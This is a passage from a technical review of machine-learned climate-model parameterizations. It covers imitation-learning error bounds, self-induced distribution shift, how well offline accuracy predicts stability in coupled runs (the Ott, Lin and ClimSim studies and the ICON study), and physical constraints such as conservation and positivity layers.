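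The method trains the learner with log loss, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to the expert's action. The probability of a run is the product of its steps' probabilities, so minimizing the summed log loss fits whole runs as well as single actions. The chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run is then of order log(N)/n, and a departure can worsen the run's outcome by at most T.

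This is compatible with the εT² bound. Longer demonstrations contain more training steps, so the error rate per step can fall to about log(N)/(nT). Putting that value into εT² gives T·log(N)/n again. The benefit depends on using the same rule throughout the run. If the learner has to fit a separate rule for each step, log(N) grows in proportion to T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

### Continuous outputs

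Both results require the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A learner can do this when the actions are chess moves, but a predicted heating rate is almost never exactly right. If every small difference counts as a mistake, ε is 1 and the bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow much faster in this setting, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out exponentially both under the expert's control and with no control. For some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic learner trained only on the expert's data has an error in operation that is exponentially larger, as T increases, than the error achievable on the expert's states.

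The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. A learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system produced them. Each expert stabilizes its own system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. A learner that imitates well must therefore destabilize one of the two systems, where its small errors then grow exponentially.

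In a simulation of such a system, a network trained by behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. Random or zero control inputs gave larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both kinds of input eventually did better than every learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain cloning works if the expert's data are spread widely enough over the possible states. In the simulation, predicting several actions at once and carrying them out as a block helped too, because the learner then responds less often to its own errors. But if the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case.

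Rounding continuous actions to a finite set of values makes log loss usable again. Cao and Xie show that the rounding error lowers performance by an amount that grows only polynomially with T if the dynamics are stable and the rounded policy's action probabilities change gradually from state to state. A small average rounding error is not enough, because a rounding scheme learned from data can be accurate on the expert's states and still violate this smoothness condition, which can greatly lower performance. More demonstrations don't remove the rounding error.

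| Result | Main assumptions | Possible extra cost over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Error rate ε on the expert's states | Up to εT² |
| Ross and colleagues | Error rate ε on the learner's own states; one mistake adds at most u | Up to uεT |
| Foster and colleagues | Log loss; deterministic expert among N candidates; n demonstrations | Order T·log(N)/n |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions; smooth, deterministic learner; stable but unknown dynamics | Exponential in T for some systems |
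| Cao and Xie | Rounded actions; stable dynamics; smooth rounded policy | Polynomial in T for the part due to rounding |

Learned parameterizations have continuous outputs, so the last two rows are the closest match. The exponential result also requires the dynamics to be unknown to the learner. Climate modellers have the host model's code, but a network trained only on stored columns doesn't use it. The result still applies only loosely, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small disturbances don't die out. It is also a worst-case result, and several of the networks described earlier ran for years.

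### A small test in a control loop

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, treats the same problem in robotics and distinguishes three errors:

- The identification error arises before deployment. Engineers often have to keep a conventional controller running while they collect data, for example to stop a robot from falling over. The controller reacts to disturbances that nobody measures, so its actions are correlated with them, and the network can learn this correlation as if it were part of the machine's behaviour.
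- The action error arises when the trained network, with its parameters now fixed, starts to act and changes the distribution of states. It is the cost of self-induced shift.
- The tracking error arises if the network continues to learn during operation. The best parameters change as the states change, and the network lags behind them.

Lippi derives an approximate formula for the shift that a fixed network causes:

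Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹·Λ·θ̃

Here θ̃ is the error in the network's parameters, Λ converts it into a push on the next state, and Φ is the matrix of slopes for the whole loop. In one dimension, with Φ = 0.95, a constant push of b moves the state by 20b, as the constant error did in the two-mode example. The formula assumes a stable loop and a small shift, so it can't predict a crash. It does show that any parameter error that affects the control will move the system somewhat.

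The accompanying simulation is very small. It has one state variable, the angle of a joint, which follows

x(k+1) = 1.05·x(k) + 0.15·x(k)³ + control + noise

The network had eight hidden units and learned from 150 samples recorded while a conventional controller moved the joint back and forth with a target amplitude of 0.3 radians. At that angle the cubic term adds only about 0.004, well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.025, so the data contained almost no information about the term. Lippi then fixed the network's parameters, left the conventional controller running alongside it, and had the joint follow a much larger motion.

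The simulation diverged in 64 of 100 trials with the fixed network. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.122, compared with 0.204 for the conventional controller alone and 0.004 for a network that continued to learn. These averages leave out the trials that diverged, so they understate the fixed network's error.

Lippi attributes the divergence to the action error. But the larger target motion came from outside the loop, so the test mixes self-induced shift with external shift. In a second experiment, the method removed the identification error, yet the fixed model still distorted the motion's amplitude by 48%. This makes the identification error an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of shift. Running the fixed network on the original small motion would have been a cleaner test.

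### From slow growth to a sudden crash

Self-induced shift is also central to the two-stage explanation that Brenowitz and colleagues propose for crashes in climate models. In the first stage, a small disturbance grows steadily until the simulated atmosphere reaches the edge of the training data. In the second, the network has to extrapolate, and the run soon crashes.

The calculated growth rates make this timing plausible. One wave grew at a rate of 1.29 per day. If it started at 0.01 times a typical variation and the training data extended to 3 times the typical variation, it would reach the edge of the data in about 4.4 days. A coupled run with that network crashed after six days. Beyond that edge, the data no longer constrain the network's slopes, so growth could be much faster. If each 30-minute step enlarged the disturbance by half, it would grow a thousandfold in under nine hours.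 The starting size, the position of the edge and the faster growth rate are invented for illustration.

Brenowitz and colleagues calculated the growth rates and measured how long the coupled runs lasted, and their averaging experiment links the two. The rest of the account is conjecture. They traced one crash back to where and when the disturbance first stood out, but did not report how far later states were from the training data or when the network's errors became large.

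Other results give mixed support to the second stage. In the 2020 comparison, the random forest, whose outputs are bounded, ran longer than the network. But the forest also responds differently to small disturbances, which could explain why it ran longer. In the averaging experiment, the runs with the largest random changes to the inputs lasted longest, even though such changes can push inputs outside the training data. Inputs outside the training data are therefore probably not enough to cause a crash if the averaged response remains moderate.

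A direct test of the two-stage account would record every state in a crashing run, its distance from the training data, and the network's error there. If the account is right, the distance should grow steadily at first, and large errors should appear only after the run has moved outside the range of the training data. Developers of a stellar-collapse code have measured such distances from the training data.

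## How far offline accuracy predicts behaviour in the loop

A cloud scheme did well offline, but Sarauer and colleagues had to change it fundamentally before it would run stably in a climate model. Researchers can't tell from individual cases like this how often offline scores are misleading. For that, they have to train many networks and run each one in its host model. This was impractical for years, because most climate models are written in Fortran and developers train networks in Python. Rasp and colleagues, for example, copied their network into the climate model's code by hand.

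### More accurate networks lasted longer

In *A Fortran-Keras Deep Learning Bridge for Scientific Computing* (2020), Ott, Pritchard and colleagues automated this step and tested 108 networks. They trained the networks on superparameterized data with strips of 32 cloud columns. The network that always crashed within 15 days had been trained on the same kind of data. They chose each network's depth, width, learning rate and other settings by random search, then ran it in the climate model and counted the steps before the simulation crashed.

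Networks with lower offline error tended to last longer. The Spearman rank correlation between offline error and the number of steps was −0.73, where −1 would mean that ranking the networks by error exactly reversed their ranking by steps, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, −0.73 means that the more accurate of two randomly chosen networks lasts longer about 77% of the time. The five best networks completed five simulated years, or 87,840 steps. An earlier network from Rasp and colleagues lasted 128 steps, less than three simulated days.

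The choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, may explain part of this correlation. The search included three optimizers, and no network trained with the simplest, stochastic gradient descent, lasted more than 1,000 steps, or about three weeks. If that optimizer also produced the least accurate networks, the overall correlation would be high even if accuracy did not predict survival among networks trained with the same optimizer. Ott and colleagues did not report the correlation for each optimizer separately. Grouping can have this effect. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) found a correlation of 0.73 in the opposite direction among fourteen networks in a stellar-collapse code, but it fell to −0.04 when they controlled for network family.

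Networks that completed their runs did not always produce a realistic climate. Almost all the networks drifted, and temperature errors in the longer runs often exceeded 10 K. Of the five networks that completed five years, only two kept the error below 2 K. However, the network with the lowest offline error was both stable and accurate, so selecting by offline error would have worked in this study.

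### Nine designs with 330 networks each

Lin and colleagues, in *Navigating the Noise*, repeated the exercise with 2,970 networks, 330 for each of nine designs. The host model simulated an ocean-covered planet where it is always southern summer, and each run lasted one simulated year unless it crashed. They dropped stochastic gradient descent and limited learning rates to a tenfold range, compared with the thousandfold range in Ott and colleagues' study. *Navigating the Noise* is therefore a better test of whether offline error can rank networks that are all reasonably good.

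The baseline design takes in temperature, relative humidity, north-south wind, ozone, sunlight and surface conditions. It also receives the heating and moistening rates from the previous step, which the researchers call memory. Each of the other designs changes one thing about the baseline. In the table, offline error is the average root-mean-square error in heating, and temperature error is the median among runs that completed the year.

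| Design | Offline error compared with baseline | Survival | Temperature error | Rank correlation between offline and coupled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.93 K/day | 42.7% | 3.48 K | 0.855 |
| Absolute-error loss | −1.2% | 75.1% | 4.64 K | 0.706 |
| No dropout | −4.0% | 28.5% | 2.51 K | 0.353 |
| Training on several climates | No detectable change | 70.0% | 3.24 K | 0.858 |
| No memory | +29% | 10.0% | 4.28 K | 0.311 |
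| Specific instead of relative humidity | +1.5% | 16.6% | 3.61 K | 0.834 |
| No ozone | No detectable change | 56.0% | 3.69 K | 0.803 |
| No solar angle | No detectable change | 53.9% | 3.34 K | 0.829 |
| No wind | No detectable change | 44.5% | 3.48 K | 0.789 |

Two changes contradict Lin and colleagues' initial hypothesis that offline error, coupled error and survival improve together. Removing memory fits the hypothesis, since it made all three worse.

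### Lower offline error with opposite effects

Training on absolute error instead of the usual squared error lowered the offline error slightly. It raised survival by 32.4 percentage points but also raised the temperature error by 1.16 K, both larger increases than any other change produced.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal nodes at each training step to prevent overfitting. Removing it reduced the offline error by 4% and the temperature error by 0.97 K, but survival fell by 14.2 points.

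Lin and colleagues leave the causes open. One possible reason for the absolute-error result is that absolute error is smallest when a network predicts the median outcome, rather than the mean, which minimizes squared error. Suppose that columns of a certain kind have no convective heating nine times out of ten and 10 K per day the tenth time. The mean is 1 K per day, but the median is zero. A network that predicts the median misses all of this heating, which would shift the average climate. It also responds less to its inputs, which could help keep the loop stable.

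The offline scores count somewhat against this explanation, because the networks trained on absolute error also had lower root-mean-square error. But a network with a low root-mean-square error can still have a small bias. Dropout may help survival by flattening a network's response.

### Training and testing on several climates

Lin and colleagues found that training on several climates made no detectable difference in the ordinary offline test but improved both survival and accuracy in coupled runs. They kept the amount of training data the same but drew equal thirds from the reference climate, a climate with seas 4 K colder, and one with seas 4 K warmer. Survival rose by 27.3 points and the temperature error fell by 0.24 K, even though the coupled runs used the reference climate. Self-induced shift could explain this, since more varied training data should help if the networks push the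 simulated atmosphere into states that are rare in the reference data.

Lin and colleagues found that a test set with all three climates was usually worse than an ordinary one at predicting how the surviving networks of a single design would rank by coupled temperature error. For the baseline design, the rank correlation fell from 0.855 with the ordinary set to 0.698 with all three climates.

The wider, three-climate test set looks more useful than the ordinary one for comparing the survival of different designs. In the published averages, the order of the nine designs by moistening error on the three-climate set is close to their order by survival, with a rank correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary set. Most of this difference comes from the design without dropout, which has the lowest moistening error on the ordinary set but a higher error than the baseline on the three-climate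 set. For heating error, the rank correlations are closer, at 0.65 for the three-climate set and 0.53 for the ordinary set. Nine designs are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the differences between them are too small to be statistically reliable.

### Ranking the survivors

Among the 141 baseline networks that survived, offline error does help predict temperature error. The correlation of 0.855 implies, under the same normal assumption as before, that in any pair of these networks, the one with the lower offline error also has the smaller temperature error about 83% of the time.

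Much of the correlation between offline and coupled error comes from dropout, though. The random search gave each network a dropout rate between 0 and 25%, and networks with higher rates tended to have larger errors both offline and in coupled runs. In the design without dropout, the correlation was only 0.353, which means that choosing the network with the lower offline error would identify the better of two in coupled runs about 62% of the time. For moisture, Lin and colleagues found no significant correlation in that design.

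A correlation shrinks when the candidates become more alike. Suppose a network's coupled error is its offline error plus an independent random part, and that these have standard deviations s and n. The correlation between offline and coupled error is then

s/√(s² + n²)

With s = 1 and n = 0.6, the correlation is 0.86. If s falls to 0.2 with n unchanged, the correlation drops to 0.32, although a given offline improvement still brings the same average improvement in the coupled run. Offline error can therefore separate poor networks from fair ones but help little in choosing among good ones.

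This also helps reconcile the two studies. Ott and colleagues searched a much wider range of learning rates and included an optimizer whose networks all crashed early. A strong relationship was more likely to appear among networks that differed so much.

### The effect of leaving out crashed runs

Leaving crashed runs out of the error comparisons, as Lin and colleagues did, could bias the results. If inaccurate networks crash in one design but complete the year in another, the second design will have a larger average error because it is more stable. This may well have happened with the absolute-error design, which had both the most completed runs and the largest temperature error.

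To check for this bias, Lin and colleagues tracked each design's median error month by month, using all runs that had not yet crashed. If losing the crashed runs had distorted the comparison with the baseline, the ranking should have changed during the year. It changed only for designs whose error was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline's. However, the check misses many of the crashed networks, because crashes were most common in the first month and a run that crashes before completing a month has no monthly error.

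Counting all the trained networks, including those that crashed, avoids survivor bias in at least one case. Half of the survivors have an error below the median, so 35% of all the networks trained on several climates completed the year with an error below 3.24 K. Only about 21% of the baseline networks completed it with an error below 3.48 K.

The same count doesn't show whether removing dropout is an improvement. About 14% of the networks without dropout completed the year with an error below 2.51 K, but the published medians don't show how many baseline networks did. Training without dropout might suit a team that can run many networks and discard those that crash, but probably not a team that can run only one.

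One year is also a short test of stability. In many of the runs that counted as stable, the errors were still growing at the end of the year.

### How many networks a comparison needs

Networks of the same design can differ so much that they hide the difference between two designs. Lin and colleagues estimated how many networks a comparison needs, based on the weakest effect they could detect, the 0.21 K increase in temperature error without ozone:

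n = (0.84 + 1.64)² / [6·γ·(P − 0.5)²]

The values 0.84 and 1.64 correspond to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% significance level. The share of networks that survive is γ, here 0.427. P, here about 0.421, is the probability that a random survivor of the better design has a larger error than a random survivor of the worse one. It would be 0.5 if the designs were equally good. The formula gives 384 networks per design.

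Comparing one surviving network from each design would therefore favour the wrong design about 42% of the time. Larger effects can be detected with fewer networks. Detecting the improvement from removing dropout takes about 29 networks per design, and detecting the improvement from training on several climates takes about 312.

A single good network can also mislead. The network with the smallest temperature biases of all 2,970 used specific humidity, but only 16.6% of the networks with that design survived. A team that had trained only this network could have concluded that specific humidity was the better choice.

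### The ClimSim dataset and the Kaggle contest

The contest built on ClimSim tested whether a much larger search for offline accuracy would also improve coupled runs. ClimSim is a public dataset of column states and cloud tendencies from a superparameterized version of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model. Zheng, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* that the dataset's designers wanted networks trained on it to be easy to put back into the host model. Zheng and colleagues also conclude from several case studies that offline skill is an inadequate indicator of coupled performance.

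In the summer of 2024, about 700 teams entered a data-science contest on Kaggle and submitted more than 10,000 sets of predictions. The organizers scored them by R² averaged over all outputs, and hundreds of teams beat the U-Net of Hu and colleagues. The contest did not include any coupled runs.

In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) then used the climate model to test the U-Net and five architectures based on the winning teams' designs. They trained each of the six architectures in five set-ups, with three seeds per set-up, which gave 90 networks. The host model was very coarse, with only 384 columns for the whole globe, but it included continents and mountains. The coupled runs lasted up to five simulated years.

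When all the architectures used the same inputs and training settings, the winners' offline lead over the U-Net almost disappeared, though the winning team's architecture, Squeezeformer, still had the best offline scores on every variable. Part of the original lead may have come from a shortcut competitors used for the stratosphere, where there is hardly any liquid cloud. They assumed that any liquid cloud there would vanish within one time step, which avoided the very poor scores the U-Net had received for it.

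| Training set-up | Effect on offline accuracy | Problems and improvements in coupled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Starting point | ConvNeXt drifted; the other five architectures were stable |
| Network also predicts its own error | Small gain | One Pao Model run crashed in year 4; one Encoder-Decoder LSTM run had a persistently high temperature error |
| Extra penalty on errors in vertical differences | Small gain | One Pure ResLSTM run crashed in year 5 |
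| Same inputs scaled in three ways | Large gain for high clouds | All U-Net, ConvNeXt and Pao Model runs crashed or drifted badly; one Squeezeformer run crashed |
| Extra inputs | Gain for every architecture | Squeezeformer crashed within ten days; two of three Pao Model runs failed; ConvNeXt's drift disappeared |

With the standard set-up, five of the six architectures ran for five years without drift on all three seeds. Lin and colleagues conclude that stability may now be the default expectation in this setting. All 90 networks used Hu and colleagues' rules about liquid and ice cloud, which probably helped stability.

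Architectures can respond differently to the same extra inputs. Adding inputs such as the heating and moistening rates from the previous two steps, the changes made by the large-scale flow, and latitude improved offline accuracy for every architecture. In coupled runs with these inputs, Squeezeformer, which scored best offline, crashed within ten days. ConvNeXt, which had drifted with the standard inputs, had the lowest temperature error of the six.

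The rates from earlier steps add a direct feedback path. In training they come from the cloud model, but in a coupled run they are the network's own outputs, so its errors can return as inputs without passing through the host. But memory isn't always harmful. It greatly improved survival in *Navigating the Noise*, and the U-Net remained stable with the extra inputs. Lin and colleagues ask whether the problem lies in attention, a mechanism in Squeezeformer and the Pao Model that can link any two levels of a column. Attention may learn links between distant levels that don't hold in a coupled run.

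Offline scores sometimes correctly predict how memory affects coupled runs. *climt-paraformer* (2026) tested a network that imitates a convection scheme, and the version with the longest memory was among the weaker ones offline and the worst overall in coupled runs.

### Differences between seeds

In the contest follow-up, networks that differed only in their seed had almost the same offline R², but some ran for years while others crashed. An offline test is little help in choosing between such networks. In the formula above, s is close to zero, so the correlation is too.

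Three seeds are also too few to measure a design's reliability. If 70% of a design's networks survive, all three will survive about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The stable result with the standard set-up is stronger evidence because it covers 15 runs from five architectures. If all five have the same survival rate, 15 successes out of 15 imply a rate of at least 82% with 95% confidence. This estimate is somewhat generous because it excludes ConvNeXt after the fact.

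Some errors varied little with the seed. In the offline test, the networks moistened the lower tropical atmosphere and dried the air above it too much, and these biases grew with heavier rainfall. In coupled runs, all the architectures produced too little water vapour, especially in the tropics. Lin and colleagues suspect that the offline biases cause persistent coupled ones and suggest penalizing average bias during training. Developers can therefore use an offline test to detect an error that all their networks share, but such an error can't help them choose between the networks.

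The main advantage of offline tests is that they need little computation. In the contest follow-up, they took less than 10 hours of GPU time, compared with 3,833 hours for the coupled runs and 4,477 for training. It makes sense to reject clearly poor networks offline before starting coupled runs. But an offline test would have favoured giving Squeezeformer the extra inputs, and only the coupled runs showed that they made it crash.

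## Physical constraints: what they prevent and what they do not

The rule about liquid and ice cloud in the 90 networks of Lin and colleagues is a physical constraint. The software applies it to every output, so it holds even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Climate modellers use four main kinds:

- Conservation laws stop the network from creating or destroying energy or water.
- Positivity keeps amounts such as cloud water from falling below zero.
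- Tendency limits cap how fast a quantity can change.
- Diagnostic relations calculate one quantity from others by a known formula, so the network doesn't have to predict it.

### Conservation laws

The water in a column of air changes only through evaporation from the surface and precipitation. For a column with three layers, and all amounts in millimetres of water per day, the balance is

top + middle + bottom = evaporation − precipitation

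where the left side adds up the changes in the layers. Suppose evaporation is 5, precipitation should be 9, and the layers should change by −2, −3 and +1. Both sides then equal −4. If a network gets the layers right but predicts precipitation of 8, the right side is −3, and 1 mm of water per day disappears.

Evaporating that much water takes about 29 watts per square metre (W/m²). The extra heating from carbon dioxide that drives climate change is on the order of 1 W/m², as Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*. Budget errors in single columns partly cancel over the globe, but even a small systematic remainder could distort a long climate run.

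Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, compared two ways to close the budget. The first adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = α·(mean squared budget violation) + (1 − α)·(mean squared prediction error)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Training with the penalty reduces the network's budget violations, but it doesn't force the budget to close on a new input.

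The second method leaves one output per conservation law for a fixed final layer to calculate. In the example, the network predicts precipitation and the changes in the top two layers, and the final layer solves for the third:

bottom = 5 − 8 − (−2) − (−3) = +2

The budget now closes exactly, but the error in precipitation has moved to the bottom layer, which should change by +1. The training objective includes this calculated output, so the network can still learn from errors in it.

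The full version closes the budgets for energy, water, infrared radiation and sunlight. The network supplies 214 of the 218 outputs. The fixed layers then solve for the remaining four: the two radiation fluxes at the surface, and then the moistening and heating of the lowest level. Beucler and colleagues trained and tested all versions offline on superparameterized simulation data for an ocean-covered planet.

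| Method | Squared prediction error (W²/m⁴) | Squared budget violation (W²/m⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Network, no constraint | 149 | 90 |
| Network, penalty with α = 0.01 | 151 | 38 |
| Network, penalty with α = 0.99 | 380 | 3 |
| Network with conservation layers | 152 | Less than 0.000000001 |

The unconstrained network violated the budgets by about 9.5 W/m² in a typical column, more than linear regression did. The conservation layers removed the violation with almost no loss of average accuracy. Errors were larger in the calculated outputs, but giving those outputs more weight in training reduced those errors.

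Developers can also apply the formula to a network after training it. This closes the budget just as well, and the overall error stays within 3%, but training then doesn't account for errors in the calculated outputs. In one comparison, the squared error of the calculated moistening was 240 with this method and 44 when layers applied the formula during training.

It is less clear how much exact conservation matters for stability. Rasp and colleagues gave their network no conservation rule, yet it nearly conserved the energy in each column, and global energy did not drift noticeably in multi-year runs. Correcting the network's outputs to conserve energy exactly did not noticeably change their main results. They could not make a similar correction for water because their setup left out condensed water.

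### Positivity and tendency limits

A grid cell can't lose more cloud water than it holds. If it holds an amount q and the network predicts a tendency r, positivity requires q + Δt·r ≥ 0. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints* describes a layer that guarantees this by replacing r with

max(r, −q/Δt)

For example, if a cell holds 3 milligrams of cloud water per kilogram of air and the network would remove 5, the layer reduces the loss to 3.

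This correction leaves the cell with 2 more milligrams of water per kilogram at the end of the step than the network originally predicted. If the other outputs had balanced the original loss, the column now gains water that has no source. Beucler and colleagues therefore place the positivity layer before the conservation layers, so that the budget calculation uses the corrected value. However, the output that closes the budget has no positivity guarantee of its own.

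A tendency limit works the same way, but with an upper and a lower bound. If r falls outside this range, the software replaces it with the nearest bound. The range can come from the training data, which gives a network roughly the bounded outputs that a random forest has automatically.

### The temperature rule for liquid and ice

The rule in the contest networks came from Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, a later version of their U-Net study. The cloud-resolving model that their network imitates keeps track only of total cloud and uses temperature T to divide it into liquid and ice. Below 253.16 K all cloud is ice, and above 273.16 K all of it is liquid. In between,

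liquid share = (T − 253.16)/20

At 258.16 K, for example, a quarter of the cloud is liquid. Hu and colleagues had their network predict only the change in total cloud. After each update, the software applies the formula to the new temperature and splits the total into liquid and ice. The network therefore can't leave liquid cloud in air that is too cold for it. The formula is exact in each small cell of the cloud-resolving model and a close approximation for averages over a column of the host model.

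A second rule, applied only in coupled runs, deletes all cloud above the tropopause, the stable boundary that stops most storms from rising further.

In the one-year runs described earlier, the two rules greatly reduced the temperature error but made no difference to survival. Without them, the temperature error could grow beyond 10 K within months, and errors in total cloud exceeded 100 mg/kg in some months. With them, cloud errors stayed within 20 mg/kg, except in one network, where they reached 50 mg/kg in the summer.

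Two of the constrained networks then ran for five years, with errors in five-year mean temperature of 0.99 K and 1.21 K. The constrained runs used both rules, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The lower tropical atmosphere still lost too much liquid cloud within hours and became too dry within the first day. Both errors lasted for years, and neither violates the rules. The contest follow-up showed that the temperature rule didn't prevent every crash either.

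The temperature rule also depends on the simple cloud physics in the training simulation. Hu and colleagues note that it would not carry over directly to more advanced cloud schemes, although a weaker version could still forbid liquid cloud below some temperature. Deleting cloud above the tropopause also removes cloud from the rare storms that do break through it.

### A cloud scheme that ran for ten years

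Sarauer and colleagues describe in unusual detail which constraints their coupled runs needed. Their network replaces the part of the ICON climate model that calculates how cloud droplets, ice crystals, rain, snow and graupel (soft hail) form, grow and change into one another. It takes the pressure, temperature and amounts of water vapour and these five kinds of condensed water in a single grid cell, and returns the rates of change of all of them except pressure. A conventional scheme still handles convection.

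The 12 days of training data came from a 5 km simulation of one northern winter and were averaged onto the host model's 80 km grid. Cloud processes were inactive in 81% of the cells. One part of the network therefore classifies each cell as active or inactive, and the software sets all tendencies to zero in inactive cells. Another part predicts the tendencies in active cells.

Before training, Sarauer and colleagues removed samples with impossible states and samples in which any type of condensed water grew more than tenfold in one step. These filters removed 1.15% of the data. They also added 2 million samples with extreme tendencies to 23 million random ones. Giving extremes too much weight made the network predict them too often and destabilized coupled runs.

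Even after training on filtered data, the network occasionally predicted small negative amounts of water, and the coupled runs crashed within days. With positivity enforced during the simulation, the runs lasted several years. Sarauer and colleagues then limited the tendencies to the range found in the training data for similar atmospheric states, and the model completed all ten planned years.

The constraints typically acted at fewer than 0.1% of grid points in any one step. On a global 80 km grid with about 80,000 columns and 40 layers, 0.1% would still be about 3,200 cells per step. Correcting so few samples would hardly change an offline score averaged over millions of them, but the runs depended on those corrections.

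Sarauer and colleagues also tried conserving water in every cell by spreading any imbalance over water vapour and the five kinds of condensed water. The runs remained stable, but the cloudiest regions moved to the wrong places. Rain and snow carry water out of a cell as they fall, so the total in one cell should not stay constant. The conventional scheme conserves water over the whole column instead. Sarauer and colleagues left the cell-by-cell rule out of their final version.

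The whole model was stable with the constrained network but took three times as long to run as with the conventional cloud scheme, partly because the software applies the network and its constraints to each cell separately.

### Survival and offline accuracy in ICON

Sarauer and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and network size. The table lists their networks from lowest to highest offline R².

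| R² | Training samples | Network parameters | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6735 | 200,000 | 340,248 | 5 days |
| 0.6812 | 20 million | 6,712 | 2 months |
| 0.6937 | 1 million | 340,248 | 4 months |
| 0.7016 | 20 million | 23,248 | 9 months |
| 0.7133 | 20 million | 87,504 | 2 years |
| 0.7215 | 5 million | 340,248 | 1.3 years |
| 0.7328 | 10 million | 340,248 | 6 years |
| 0.7414 | 20 million | 1,345,560 | At least 10 years |
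| 0.7421 (final choice) | 20 million | 340,248 | At least 10 years |
| 0.7461 | 30 million | 340,248 | At least 10 years |

The networks rank in the same order by survival as by R², except for the two at 0.7133 and 0.7215. Sarauer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that offline skill alone is a poor measure of stability.

R² ranked these networks in nearly the right order, but nothing in the offline test shows that a network scoring 0.72 will crash after 1.3 years while one scoring 0.74 will run for ten. From the lowest-scoring network to the one finally chosen, each 0.01 gain in R² went with survival at least 2.6 times as long, on average. A developer could easily dismiss such a small gain as unimportant.

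The networks are also unusually easy to rank here, as they were in Ott and colleagues' study, because they differ so much in quality. Only their size and training data vary, and up to a point, more of either improves the fit for both common and rare states. The ICON table gives one survival time per network design, so it doesn't show how much survival would vary with the seed.

Constraints can change how long a run lasts without changing R² much. Sarauer and colleagues built the constraints into the network but do not state which ones each run in the table used. Nine of the ten runs lasted for months or years, whereas runs without the positivity constraint crashed within days, so those nine almost certainly had it. The tenth run, which lasted five days, probably did too.

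It is hard to tell whether every run had tendency limits. Runs with only a positivity constraint lasted several years, so some of the shorter runs may have lacked the limits. If so, part of the apparent benefit of more data or a larger network would come from the limits.

In the run that lasted 1.3 years, high latitudes became steadily colder and the tropics warmer until the model crashed. The positivity constraint was probably active, and if so, it kept water amounts from going negative while the climate drifted.

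### Errors in the ten-year run

To compare the network fairly with the conventional cloud scheme, Sarauer and colleagues adjusted the rest of ICON separately for each. They then scored each version by its remaining mismatch with observed clouds and radiation, with zero meaning a perfect match. Both versions scored 0.14 in January, but in July the network version scored 0.47 and the conventional one 0.21.

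They suspect that the network had adapted too closely to the winter conditions in its training data. It also had two fewer adjustable settings than the conventional scheme, which may have contributed but would not by itself explain why the problem appeared only in July. Training the same network on several seasons would test their explanation. *Global climate modeling with improved precipitation characteristics by learning physics* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 days from each season for a different model, and three types of network ran stably in it. But that model kept its conventional scheme near the surface, and its networks replaced more than the cloud scheme.

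The ten-year ICON run did not drift, but it had too much cloud. Average cloud cover was 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for the conventional scheme and 63.5% in observations. The clouds reduced absorbed sunlight by 57.6 W/m², about 7 W/m² more than observed. R² for the map of cloud cover was 0.68 with the conventional scheme but −0.57 with the network, meaning the network's map fit the observations worse than using the observed average everywhere.

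Global surface temperature was almost exactly right, but this is weak evidence that the simulated climate is good. The simulation used prescribed sea surface temperatures, so the extra reflected sunlight could not cool the ocean. A simulation with an ocean that responds to the clouds would be a harder test of stability. Sarauer and colleagues have not tested the scheme in a warmer climate either.

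### What conservation leaves free

A network can conserve energy and still make a simulation unstable. Suppose an error leaves one of two equal-mass layers in a column 0.01 K warmer than the other. At each step, the network moves heat from the cooler layer to the warmer one, changing each temperature by 5% of the difference. One layer gains exactly what the other loses, so total energy stays constant, but the temperature difference grows by 10% per step. It reaches 100 K after about 97 steps, or two days with 30-minute steps.

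If the network moved the same amount of heat in the opposite direction, the difference would shrink by 10% per step. Both networks satisfy the conservation law, because the law restricts the total, not the response to a disturbance. A tendency limit would slow the growth but might not stop it in time. With a limit of 0.5 K per step, each layer could still warm or cool by 24 K in a day.

The four conservation laws in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints* impose four equations on 218 outputs, so 214 outputs can still respond wrongly. Individual errors can also be large and still satisfy conservation, as long as they cancel in the total. The network with conservation layers predicted the combined energy change in a column more accurately than the unconstrained network, but it was not more accurate on the separate heating and moistening terms.

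Exact conservation also did not prevent large errors in a warmer climate. When Beucler, Rasp and colleagues warmed the sea surface by 4 K, the squared error of their exactly conserving network rose from 169 to 567 W²/m⁴, although its budgets still closed. The unconstrained network's error rose from 156 to 633. *Achieving Conservation of Energy* treats the smaller increase as evidence that constraints help networks generalize, but a network with only a weak penalty for violating conservation had a lower error than the exact one, at 471.

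*Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020) reached a more cautious conclusion from later tests. Networks failed in the warmer tropics with or without conservation layers, making errors such as convective moistening five times too strong.

### When a constraint hides a fault

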